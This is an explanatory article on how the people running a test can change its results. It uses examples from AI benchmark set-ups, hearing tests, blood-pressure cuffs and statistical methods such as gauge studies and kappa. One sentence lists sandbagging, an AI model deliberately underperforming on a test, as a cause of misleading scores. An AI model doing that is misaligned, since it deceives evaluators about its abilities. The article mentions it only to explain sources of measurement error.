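# Validity of tests whose results depend on how operators carry them out

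## What a procedure-dependent test is and who counts as its operator

A procedure-dependent test gives a meaningful result only if somebody sets it up, runs it and scores it correctly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models, is such a test. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI ran the same model on its own software with two settings switched on, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's scores tripled.

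Nothing suggests that either team was careless. OpenAI's two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning during a game and condense a long history so it can keep using it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The two scores therefore measure somewhat different things about the same model, and a reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell. People who measure blood pressure, interview patients or compare fingerprints face the same difficulty, and metrology, the science of measurement, has an established vocabulary for it.

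### Target, procedure and operator

Most of that vocabulary comes from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The target of a test, which metrologists call the measurand, is the property or component that the tester wants to measure. JCGM, in *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" is there because people sometimes measure something else. In one of JCGM's examples, the user wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C and has expanded slightly. The user can correct for this because physicists know how much steel expands, but no comparable formula converts GPT-5.6 Sol's score under one set-up into its score under the other.

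A procedure is the detailed description of how to carry out the measurement, including any calculation that leads to the result. JCGM notes that it usually has enough detail "to enable an operator to perform a measurement". The operator is therefore the person or team that sets up, runs or scores the test. A team counts as one operator if its members contribute to the same measurement. *Repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the reference dictionary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, explains that the VIM uses the plural "operators" to cover measurements to which two or more people contribute.

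The operator of an automated test is the engineer who configures it. She is still the operator if she runs someone else's software with every default unchanged, because accepting a default is a decision about the test, even if she doesn't realize she has made it. A language model that marks answers is part of the apparatus, not an operator. The operator is whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions.

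An execution error is a departure from the procedure that people assume when they interpret the result, so the reader's assumption matters as much as the operator's conduct. ARC Prize followed the procedure if a reader takes the 7.8% as a comparison between models under the same standard set-up. But if the reader takes it as the most that GPT-5.6 Sol can do, leaving the two settings off was a departure, however carefully ARC Prize ran the games. An execution error is silent if the test still returns a plausible result and no warning.

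JCGM, in *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error*, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value, and warns against confusing it with a mistake. An execution error, by contrast, is something an operator does or omits, and it may change the measurement error greatly or not at all.

Two other problems can look like execution errors. A defective test item gives a wrong result even when the operator does everything right. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how a task in Terminal-Bench, a test of technical computer work, can require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grading program checks one particular location. Deliberate underperformance by a model, which researchers call sandbagging, can also produce a misleading score even when the items are sound and the operator has followed the procedure.

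### Repeatability, reproducibility, reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the results are when somebody measures the same thing again. It has two versions, depending on who repeats the measurement and how.

Repeatability is agreement between repeated measurements by the same operator under the same conditions. JCGM, in *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, requires the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location to stay the same over a short period. Reproducibility is agreement between measurements of the same thing by different operators, sites or set-ups. JCGM allows the procedures to differ too, and asks that a specification state which conditions changed and which did not, where practical. In the 2023 edition of ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the international standards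 body ISO says that a method's results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

Scores can vary widely even when the same configuration is rerun. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which AI models use software tools, included a repeatability check of one such test, LiveMCPBench. In 23 complete runs of one configuration on the same 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Part of the variation came from the model, which took different routes through the tasks. The rest came from the grading, because a language model wrote new key points for each task in every run, so the criteria for the same task could differ between runs. If two laboratories had published scores of 60% and 75% for this model, nobody could have inferred from those figures alone that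 the laboratories had done anything differently.

Readers of AI results often compare scores from different operators. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models whose developers release the weights, found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the compared models under one set-up. Readers usually can't work out what changed between two scores, either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 published results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that 98% of the results lacked at least one detail on a minimal list of what a second team would need to repeat the run, which falls well short of what JCGM asks for.

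Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the target. One score can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another, as the two readings of the 7.8% show. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats reliability as a precondition for validity, arguing that a procedure that gives a different answer every time "cannot be measuring anything about the model". That is a little too strong for the LiveMCPBench runs, whose mean is much steadier than any single run, and the chapter recommends repeated trials for this kind of noise. Inferring validity from reliability is more dangerous than treating reliability as a precondition.

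### Scatter and a shared wrong target

Suppose four teams test a model, X, on 100 arithmetic problems, of which X can solve 80. The teams word their prompts differently and get scores of 76, 79, 81 and 84. These differences are scatter around the true score. No team is exactly right, but the average is 80, and results from more teams would help to estimate the true score more precisely.

Suppose all four teams now take their settings from the same guide, which limits every answer to 200 words. X writes out its working at length, so on the longer problems the text breaks off before the answer. The teams get 61, 62, 62 and 63. These scores are four times closer together than before, but each is at least 17 points too low, because the teams have very reliably measured how many problems X can solve in 200 words.

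Suppose a second model, Y, can solve 70 problems and writes briefly. Under the same limit, it scores 69 with every team. All four teams conclude that Y is better at arithmetic than X, and a reader who counts their results as four independent confirmations will believe it. A fifth team using the same guide would add to the false confidence. Someone has to notice that the answers are missing, either by reading the outputs or by giving the model a problem for which the correct result of the run is already known.

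In ISO's terms, the first set of results lacks precision (closeness of the results to one another) and the second lacks trueness (closeness of their average to the true or accepted value). Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates lack of trueness with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. This error is milder because the thermometer still ranks warm and cold rooms correctly, whereas the word limit takes 18 points from X and one from Y, which reverses their order. Neither bias shows up in statistics on the spread of results, because a bias shared by all the measurements doesn't add to the spread.

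### The parts of an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of the teams' guide is a long chain of settings. The table lists its parts in the order an item passes through them. A test without an agent has no scaffold and sometimes no machine.

| Part | What it is | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions or tasks, with reference answers or success criteria | Which version of the set to use, and which items to run |
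| Prompt | The text that presents an item to the model | The wording, the answer format, and how long the output may be |
| Model as served | The model as the operator reaches it, through particular hardware, software and provider settings | Which provider and interface to call, how much randomness to allow, how much reasoning to request |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let a model act as an agent | Which tools to supply, what to keep in memory, when to stop |
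| Machine | The computer or virtual environment in which an agent works | Which software to install, what network access and resources to give |
| Answer extraction | The step that finds the final answer in the output | Which forms of answer to recognise, and what to do when none appears |
| Grader | The person, program or language model that decides whether an output succeeds | Who or what grades, and by which criteria |
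| Counting rule | The rule that turns individual outcomes into a published score | How many attempts to allow, and how to treat failed or excluded runs |

The harness is the software that presents the items, records the outputs and computes the scores. The word causes confusion because Anthropic calls this software the "evaluation harness" and uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold, while OpenAI and ARC Prize use "harness" for software that also manages the model's memory during a game. Anthropic adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. An agent's score therefore reflects both, even if a leaderboard names only the model.

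Even the simplest test leaves some choices to the operator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each implementation worded the prompt differently, and the four used three different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

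A decision in one part of the procedure can also force a decision in another. Epoch AI recounts that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the infrastructure. That trouble raised the question of which items to include and how to count the missing ones.

The operator does not control every choice that affects the result. Engineers at a model provider decide how to run the model on their hardware, and the operator may never learn what they decided. These engineers are not operators of the test, because they do not set it up or score it, but the operator did choose their service.

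### What automation changes

A test run by an automated harness still has an operator, who configures the harness instead of reading questions aloud or marking papers by hand. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, covers 72 fields in the tests' pipelines. When the auditors standardised these pipelines, they had to list the places where another choice would have been just as defensible.

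Writing down the main settings does not remove the problem. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal configuration: the same numerical precision, no worked examples in the prompt, 300 test items, the same random seed, and selection of the model's most probable next word at each step. The scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The paper does not interpret these gaps as scatter between packages, because each package scores a different object. On TruthfulQA, for instance, one package compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers instead of scoring a written answer.

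In this third situation, the operators disagree because each has a different target, so the average of their three scores would not estimate anything in particular. ISO's standard does not cover this case either, because it applies only when everyone measures the same item in exactly the same way.

Results can also vary with the set-up when one organisation runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize labelled both figures, but press reports, including TNW's launch coverage, as TNW later admitted, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. They therefore credited the newer model with a gain that came partly from the change of harness.

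Automation also changes the form of mistakes. An examiner may misread an instruction with just one candidate, and the odd result stands out from the others. A wrong line in a configuration file affects every item in the same way, on every rerun and in every laboratory that copies the file. The results then agree closely, as they did for the four teams with the 200-word limit.

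## How a mistake in execution can give a normal result

If somebody leaves a thermometer on a radiator, it may show 60 °C, and no nurse will write that down as a patient's temperature. If somebody leaves it on a sunny windowsill, it may show 37 °C. A nurse who picks it up, takes it out of the patient's mouth too soon and writes down 37 °C has recorded the temperature of the windowsill. Her mistake is silent because three conditions hold together:

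1. Something other than the target can produce the reading.
2. The reading falls in the range that the operator expects.
3. No step in the procedure shows which of the two sources produced it.

The radiator also produced a reading, but its value showed that something was wrong. Requiring the thermometer to start below 35 °C would have revealed the mistake with the windowsill as well. Operators can rarely stop other sources from producing a reading, and they cannot choose which values look normal, so protection against these mistakes has to come mostly from a step that tells the sources apart.

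Here, a normal result means a value that the test often gives, even if it isn't a healthy one, as can happen in hearing tests.

### A hearing test without masking

Pure-tone audiometry measures the quietest tone a person can hear in each ear, at several pitches. The operator plays tones through an earphone, and the person presses a button when she hears one. Under the British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018), the operator lowers the tone in steps of 10 decibels (dB) until the person stops responding, then raises it in steps of 5 dB until she responds again, and repeats this. The threshold is the lowest level at which she responds at least twice and on at least half of the ascents. On the scale audiologists use, normal thresholds are near 0 dB and higher thresholds mean worse hearing. An average threshold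 of 41 to 70 dB counts as moderate hearing loss, and one above 95 dB as profound.

The earphone delivers the tone to one ear, but the skull carries some of it to the other. According to the Society, the tone loses 40 to 80 dB on the way with earphones that rest on the ear or surround it, and at least 55 dB with earphones that fit correctly inside the ear canal. An operator who tests a deaf ear keeps making the tone louder, so the other ear may eventually hear it despite this loss.

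An invented patient hears tones at 0 dB in her left ear, is completely deaf in her right ear, and has a skull that takes 50 dB off a tone that crosses it. When the operator raises the tone in the right earphone to 50 dB, it reaches her left ear at 0 dB, so she hears it and presses the button. The operator then enters a threshold of 50 dB for the right ear, and the chart shows moderate hearing loss in an ear that hears nothing. Audiologists call such a threshold a "shadow" of the better ear. The patient has followed the standard instructions, which tell her to press the button whichever ear she hears the tone in. Asking her which ear it was would not settle the matter, since the Society warns that many people cannot easily judge.

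The second half of the test makes the error worse. The operator places a vibrator on the bone behind the ear, which sends the tone to the inner ear without passing through the ear canal. An ear with a blockage hears badly through the earphone but well through the vibrator, while an ear with a damaged inner ear or nerve hears badly through both. But the skull barely weakens the vibration, if at all, so the patient's left inner ear picks up the tone at about 0 dB. Her chart now shows the right ear hearing at 50 dB through the earphone and at 0 dB through the vibrator.

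Anyone who reads that chart as it stands will conclude that she has a blocked ear with a healthy inner ear. The two false thresholds are consistent with each other, and together they fit a different disorder. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, lists earwax and fluid in the middle ear among the causes of a blockage. A benign tumour is one of the rarer causes of inner-ear and nerve damage.

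To remove the error, the operator masks the left ear with a steady noise, which raises that ear's threshold (the quietest tone it can detect) by a known amount, and then measures the right ear's threshold again. She starts the noise at the left ear's threshold and raises it in steps of 10 dB. The table gives idealised results for the invented patient and for a second patient whose right ear really has a threshold of 50 dB.

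| Noise in the left ear | Threshold measured when the right ear is deaf | Threshold measured when the right ear hears at 50 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB |
| 10 dB | 60 dB | 50 dB |
| 20 dB | 70 dB | 50 dB |
| 30 dB | 80 dB | 50 dB |

Before masking, the two patients have the same chart. With masking, the measured threshold of the first patient's deaf ear rises by one decibel for every decibel of noise, because the other ear is hearing the tone and the noise is in that ear. This continues until the audiometer reaches its maximum output, and the operator then marks on the chart that she has not found the true threshold. The second patient's threshold does not change. The British Society of Audiology tells operators to keep increasing the noise until three successive noise levels give the same threshold, to within 5 dB.

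The logic applies well beyond audiology. The operator changes the suspected source of the reading without changing the target. If the reading changes, it came from the suspected source.

The Society's rules also tell operators when to mask. They must do so when the thresholds of the two ears differ by at least 40 dB, or by at least 55 dB with earphones inside the ear canal. These figures are the smallest losses across the skull, so the rule covers even patients whose skulls block very little sound. Operators must normally also mask when the threshold through the vibrator is at least 10 dB better than the threshold through the earphone. The invented patient meets both criteria, so her unmasked chart shows that masking was needed, but only a reader who knows the rules would notice.

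An operator can also mask badly. CSHBC's *Clinical Masking for Audiometric Testing in Adults* (2026), a protocol from British Columbia, uses the term "undermasking" for noise too weak to stop the other ear from hearing the tone. Noise that is too strong crosses the skull and interferes with the ear under test. In some patients with blockages in both ears, no level in between works, and StatPearls advises the operator to mark the results and state that masking was not possible.

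Masking also does not stop a patient from responding to a strong low tone felt as vibration on the skin, because the noise only helps keep the other ear from hearing the tone. When the vibrator sits behind the ear, some patients can feel a 250 Hz tone at as little as 25 dB.

### Substitution and graded bias

The unmasked hearing test is a case of substitution, in which the reading comes from something other than the target. A simple way to recognise substitution is to imagine that the target changes and consider whether the reading would change too. Here, the operator would write down 50 dB whether the true threshold of the patient's right ear was 70 dB or 120 dB.

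The other source can be the operator's own behaviour. In hearing tests for very young children, the operator makes a sound and watches for a reaction. The British Academy of Audiology's *Review into NHS Lothian Paediatric Audiology* (2021) reported that staff at the Scottish service tended to reduce their distracting play just before the sound, which cued the child. Staff also accepted stares, twitches and eye movements as responses. A deaf child who looks up because the game has paused gets the same result as a child who heard the sound. The reviewers examined 1,113 records and found significant failures in the care of 155 children.

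With a graded bias, by contrast, the reading still depends on the target, but the mistake shifts it. Using the wrong size of blood-pressure cuff is a well-measured example. *Effects of Cuff Size on the Accuracy of Blood Pressure Readings* (Ishigami, Charleston and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2023) reports a randomised crossover trial in Baltimore, in which every participant received every treatment and so served as their own comparison. The 195 adults each had four sets of three automated readings. The first three sets used a cuff of the right size, one that was too small and one that was too large, in random order. The fourth set always used the right size.

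The main question was what happens when a clinic uses its regular cuff on everyone. The differences below are in systolic pressure, the higher number in a blood-pressure reading.

| Cuff the person needed | Mean error with the regular cuff | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −3.6 mm Hg | −5.6 to −1.7 |
| Large | +4.8 mm Hg | 3.0 to 6.6 |
| Extra-large | +19.5 mm Hg | 16.1 to 22.9 |

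The bias is graded because the error grows with the mismatch between cuff and arm. A reading taken with the wrong cuff is still informative, since a patient whose pressure rises will normally get a higher number, but it can badly mislead a doctor. Patients who need an extra-large cuff and have a true systolic pressure of 120 mm Hg would average about 140 with the regular cuff, well above the 130 mm Hg that the trial used to divide participants into higher and lower pressure.

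Subtracting the average error of 19.5 from such a reading does not reliably correct it for a particular patient. The size and even the direction of the error varied between individuals, which the researchers listed among the trial's limitations, according to Patient Care Online (2023), a medical news site. The sensible remedy is to change the cuff, but this is harder at home than in a clinic because manufacturers usually supply home monitors with a single cuff size, according to *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important*, an Australian analysis.

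If the operator tests one thing in place of another, the result can't be corrected afterwards. The right ear's threshold can't be calculated from the left ear's, for example, so an operator who tested the wrong ear has to repeat the test. The same is true of an AI evaluation in which the wrong model answered the questions.

Substitution in individual items can look like a graded bias in the total score. In the earlier example, answers cut off by the 200-word limit were marked wrong regardless of the model's arithmetic. Scores on the finished answers still depended on its arithmetic, so the total looked somewhat low instead of meaningless. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether the model was slightly worse at every problem or was cut off before answering some of them.

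### How misexecuted tests lower sensitivity

When operators measure something other than the target in only some tests, the average error is a poor summary, because most results are sound and the rest carry no information about the target. The number of cases the test misses is more useful.

The sensitivity of a test is the share of affected people whom it correctly identifies as affected. Let *s* be the sensitivity when operators carry out the test properly, *e* the share of tests that they misexecute, and *q* the chance that a misexecuted test on an affected person reads normal. A properly executed test, with probability 1 − *e*, finds the condition with probability *s*. A misexecuted one, with probability *e*, finds it with probability 1 − *q*. Adding the two gives:

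effective sensitivity = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *q*)

Suppose that *s* is 0.90, *e* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.95. These numbers are invented. The effective sensitivity is then 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815. For 1,000 affected people, the results look like this:

| Execution | People tested | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Misexecuted | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 815 | 185 |

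The one test in ten that was done incorrectly accounts for 95 of the 185 missed cases, or about half. With a sensitivity of 0.90, these tests would still have missed ten cases if done correctly. The mistakes therefore caused 85 additional missed cases, reducing the number detected from 900 to 815.

Improving the instrument helps little. If engineers raise *s* from 0.90 to 0.99 and operators work as before, effective sensitivity rises only to 0.896, and mistakes in execution cause 95 of the 104 missed cases. Even with a perfect instrument, effective sensitivity could not exceed 0.905.

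The value of *e* must be the share of tests on affected people that are carried out incorrectly, which can differ greatly from the share among all tests. An audiologist who never masks makes no mistake with the many patients who don't need masking, so her overall error rate may be 2% even though she incorrectly tests almost every patient who is deaf in one ear.

Real values of *e* are hard to find because unnoticed errors don't get counted. The Lothian service is a partial exception. In a follow-up audit, reviewers for the British Academy of Audiology examined recordings for 828 children whose brainstem response to sound had been tested, and judged that 255 of the tests (31%) had not met the specification in force at the time. This percentage only approximates *e*, because a test can break the specification and still give the right answer. The reviewers could establish the hearing of 104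 of these 255 children with confidence from the rest of their records, and recommended that the service recall the other 151, about 18% of the 828.

Researchers often measure *s* with trained staff, but other people then use the test. *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test* reported that this rapid COVID-19 test had a sensitivity of 74% when trained health workers carried it out and 57% when patients or their caregivers did. If a misexecuted test never detects an infection, so that *q* is 1, the formula implies that the patients and caregivers misexecuted about 23% of their tests beyond whatever the health workers got wrong. Silent errors are possible because a poor swab from an infected person can give the same negative result as a good swab from a healthy one, and the test has no specific control for sample quality.

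However, the evidence that untrained people do worse is weak. The difference in the BinaxNOW study was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and *A prospective diagnostic evaluation of accuracy of self-taken and healthcare worker-taken swabs*, a British study, found higher sensitivity for swabs that people took themselves (90.5%) than for those that health workers took (78.3%). How often an operator gets the procedure wrong therefore has to be measured, not inferred from her training.

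### Why healthy subjects cannot reveal the fault

A clinic may check its procedure by trying it on its own staff, who are close at hand and mostly healthy. If they all get normal results, the clinic has learned very little, because a mistake that tends to produce normal results can still give healthy people the correct result.

The check can even make a faulty procedure look better than a sound one. In the invented example above, a proper test might give a normal result for 95% of healthy people and a misexecuted one for 99%. With one test in ten misexecuted, 95.4% of healthy people get a normal result, slightly more than if every operator had done the test properly. The mistakes lower sensitivity from 90% to 81.5%, but if 1% of a population of 10,000 has the condition, the share of all results that are correct rises from 94.95% to 95.26%. A manager who watched only overall accuracy would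 think the service had improved.

In audiometry, an operator who has never learned to mask can still test a colleague with good hearing without error because, according to StatPearls, a normal audiogram meets none of the criteria for masking. The British Society of Audiology prescribes a daily check, in which someone with good enough hearing to notice faults listens to the equipment, and a weekly check, in which someone tests a person whose hearing is on record and looks for deviations of 10 dB or more. These checks can reveal a broken earphone or a drifting tone, but if the weekly subject hears well in both ears, they cannot reveal an operator who fails to mask. To detect that mistake, the clinic needs a control run on someone with one ear already known to be deaf.

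### Why an expected result gets less scrutiny

People could still catch many silent errors by rechecking how they obtained a result, but they do this mostly when the result surprises them. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues studied discussions of 165 experiments in three leading molecular-biology laboratories. According to the science writer Regina Nuzzo, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015), the scientists blamed the way the experiment had been carried out for 88% of the results that did not fit their expectations. Results that did fit got little or no scrutiny.

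It is often reasonable to blame the method for a surprising result, because such a result is more likely than an unsurprising one to come from a mistake, if the expectation rests on good evidence. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of scientific measurements, gives the example of an apparent discovery of neutrinos that travelled faster than light, a claim that was dropped before publication. But checking only the surprising results can introduce bias. Suppose that a laboratory makes ten mistakes, five of which push results towards what it expects and five away from it. If it investigates only the surprising results, it may find and correct the latter five. The remaining five all push results towards what it expects, so the corrections have turned scatter into bias.

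Nichols and Hull, who made early measurements of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Bell and Green later found errors in their calculations. Nichols and Hull had used a wrong value for a physical constant, taken some logarithms to base ten instead of base *e*, and made several mistakes with units. The corrected result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if their mistakes had spoiled the agreement. That is a guess about their motives, but he also cites broader evidence. Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies, covering about 140,000 observations, in which human observers' records could be compared with machine records. Roughly two-thirds of the observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis, whereas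 unbiased errors would have split evenly.

Clinic staff usually expect a normal result. At the Lothian service, the British Academy of Audiology found that staff relied too heavily on parents' impressions, especially when parents were not worried, and that this probably led staff to look for evidence of normal hearing. When other tests on the same children gave results incompatible with normal hearing, staff did not question the conflict. In three cases, they were still assessing a child's hearing as normal when another centre, asked for a second opinion, immediately diagnosed profound deafness.

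Even a later, correct result did not always reveal that the earlier ones were wrong. When some children became old enough for a more reliable test and it showed hearing loss, staff recorded the loss as progressive, meaning that the child's hearing had deteriorated since the earlier tests, so the earlier normal results still seemed correct. Between 2009 and 2018, the average age at diagnosis was 1,653 days (about four and a half years), compared with 109 days in England in 2018.

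Expectation was only one cause. The reviewers attributed the failures to a lack of scientific leadership and knowledge and to the absence of routine quality checks. They also noted that nearly all staff had received inaccurate training in-house. Colleagues who had learned the same mistakes were unlikely to notice them in one another's work. Failures also occurred outside Lothian. *Kingdon review of children's hearing services* (Kingdon, 2025) found that failures in England had harmed nearly 300 children, which is probably an underestimate. The service there had escaped outside scrutiny because people assumed it was low-risk.

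## How to measure the variation that operators cause

Two laboratories can get different scores for the same AI model by chance, even if they run the test the same way, as the LiveMCPBench runs showed. A researcher can separate chance from differences between operators if every operator measures every object more than once, which statisticians call a crossed design. The objects can be patients, steel rods, DNA samples or AI models.

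With a crossed design, the researcher can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + object effect + operator effect + interaction + repeat error

The object effect is the distance between an object's average, taken over all operators, and the overall mean. The operator effect is the distance between an operator's average, taken over all objects, and the overall mean. For example, a lenient examiner may give everyone two points too many. Interaction is the effect of a particular operator on a particular object. For example, a laboratory that limits the length of answers lowers the scores of wordy models but hardly affects those of brief ones. Repeat error is the variation that remains when the same operator measures the same object again under the same conditions.

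If these parts are independent of one another, their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up:

total variance = object variance + operator variance + interaction variance + repeat-error variance

Some of these variances can't be separated if the design is incomplete. If every operator measures each object only once, an unusual score could come from an interaction between operator and object or from random error. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about models and test items. If each developer tests only its own model, a high score could reflect either a better model or a more lenient tester.

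### Three operators and two models

In this invented example, three operators each test models A and B twice. Each operator's two scores for a model differ by two points.

| Operator | Mean score, model A | Mean score, model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 73 | +8 |
| 2 | 75 | 76 | −1 |
| 3 | 78 | 70 | +8 |
| Average | 78 | 73 | +5 |

To estimate the variances, the researcher computes a mean square for each source of variation. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. For repeat error, each of the twelve runs is one point from the mean of its pair, so the squares add up to 12. Each of the six pairs has one free deviation, so the mean square is 12/6 = 2.

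To measure the interaction, the researcher predicts each cell of the table from the averages and subtracts the prediction from the actual figure. Operator 2's average is 75.5, the same as the overall mean, so the prediction for operator 2 and model A is A's average, 78. The actual figure is 75, three points lower. The other two cells for model A are 1.5 points above their predictions, and the differences for model B are the same size with opposite signs. The squares of the six differences add up to 27, or 54 when each cell counts for its two runs. Only two of the differences are free to vary, so the mean square is 54 divided by 2, or 27.

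The same method gives 9 for operators and 75 for models. Both figures also include interaction and repeat error, so the researcher subtracts the interaction mean square from each and divides the result by the number of runs in each average.

| Source | Mean square | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 75 | (75 − 27) / 6 = 8 |
| Operators | 9 | (9 − 27) / 4 = −4.5, set to 0 |
| Interaction | 27 | (27 − 2) / 2 = 12.5 |
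| Repeat error | 2 | 2 |

An estimate of variance can be negative even though the true variance can't. The operators' averages are 77, 75.5 and 74, which have a variance of 2.25. Interaction and repeat error alone would typically give three such averages a variance of 6.75, so the averages are closer together than one would expect even if no operator were generally strict or lenient. Researchers usually record a negative estimate as zero.

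Who runs the test matters, though someone who compared only these averages would conclude otherwise. Operator 2's results reverse the ranking, and the interaction variance is larger than the variance between the models. If different operators test the two models, A's lead can range from 2 to 11 points, depending on who tests which.

The coefficient for comparing models gives the share of the variance in the observed averages that comes from the models:

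coefficient = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / operators + repeat-error variance / (operators × runs))

"Runs" means the number of runs by each operator on each model. With one operator and one run, the coefficient is 8 / (8 + 12.5 + 2) = 0.36. With three operators and two runs each, it is 8 / (8 + 4.17 + 0.33) = 0.64. The formula leaves out the operator variance because a generous operator adds the same number of points to both models. The variance would have to be included to judge whether a model had passed a fixed mark, such as 75.

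All these estimates are very imprecise. The model variance is estimated from a single difference between two models. The three operators' differences average 5 points with a standard error of 3, and if these operators are a sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −8 to 18. The study therefore doesn't establish that A is better. Without operator 2, the same calculation would have given an interaction variance of zero and a coefficient of 0.94 for one operator and one run, instead of 0.36. A useful study needs many more objects and operators.

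### Gauge studies and generalizability theory

Engineers use the crossed design to check measuring instruments. In a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, several people each measure the same parts two or three times with the same gauge. Engineers call the repeat-error variance "repeatability" and the sum of the operator and interaction variances "reproducibility". In the example, repeatability is 2 and reproducibility is 12.5, so measurement accounts for 14.5 of the total variance of 22.5. The measurement standard deviation is therefore 80% of the total standard deviation. A common rule of thumb in the car industry is to reject a gauge if this figure exceeds 30%.

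Psychologists arrived at similar calculations through generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. They treat the operators in a study as a sample from all the operators who might have run the test, and ask how well a result would hold up with others. The work has two stages. A G-study estimates the variances, and a D-study then uses them to plan later measurements. For example, the researcher in the invented study may be able to afford six runs per model and can share them out in several ways:

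| Operators | Runs by each operator on each model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.77 |

Five extra runs by the same operator raise the coefficient only from 0.356 to 0.384, because they reduce only repeat error, which was already small. Spreading the six runs over six operators takes no more computing time and more than doubles the coefficient. The researcher would need 17 operators, with one run each, to reach 0.90. The best plan would be different if repeat error were large and the operators were nearly interchangeable.

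The theory can also include test items. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for models that answer several items and receive scores from several raters. More items reduce the variance from a model being unusually good at particular questions, but only more raters reduce the variance from a rater favouring particular models. For the same reason, enlarging a benchmark from 500 tasks to 5,000 would not help much if two laboratories disagree because of their set-ups.

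### Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation

Some operators give verdicts instead of numbers. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of cases in which they give the same verdict, but two people who both pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each operator gave verdicts at random while keeping their actual proportions of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

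Kappa depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how carefully the operators work, so it is risky to compare kappas from different sets of answers. Suppose two operators mark 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, of which each operator passes 5. They agree on 90% of the answers. Each passes 90 answers in total, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they had instead both passed 45 answers and both failed 45, with the same 10 disagreements, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

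Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily.

For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from the objects. It suits this purpose better than an ordinary correlation, which can be perfect even when one operator always gives ten points more than another. The version for absolute agreement includes the operator variance in the total. Two operators who always differ by ten points have an operator variance of 50, so if the objects also have a variance of 50 and nothing else varies, the result is 0.50. The version for consistency leaves out the operator variance and gives 1. Both versions give 0.36 for a single run in the earlier example because the estimated operator variance there was zero. A report that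 doesn't name the version can make operators look more interchangeable than they are.

### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Researchers often judge a test by whether its scores go with something else, such as whether a model's coding score goes with how useful programmers find the model. Unreliable measurement makes that relationship look weaker than it is. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

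observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

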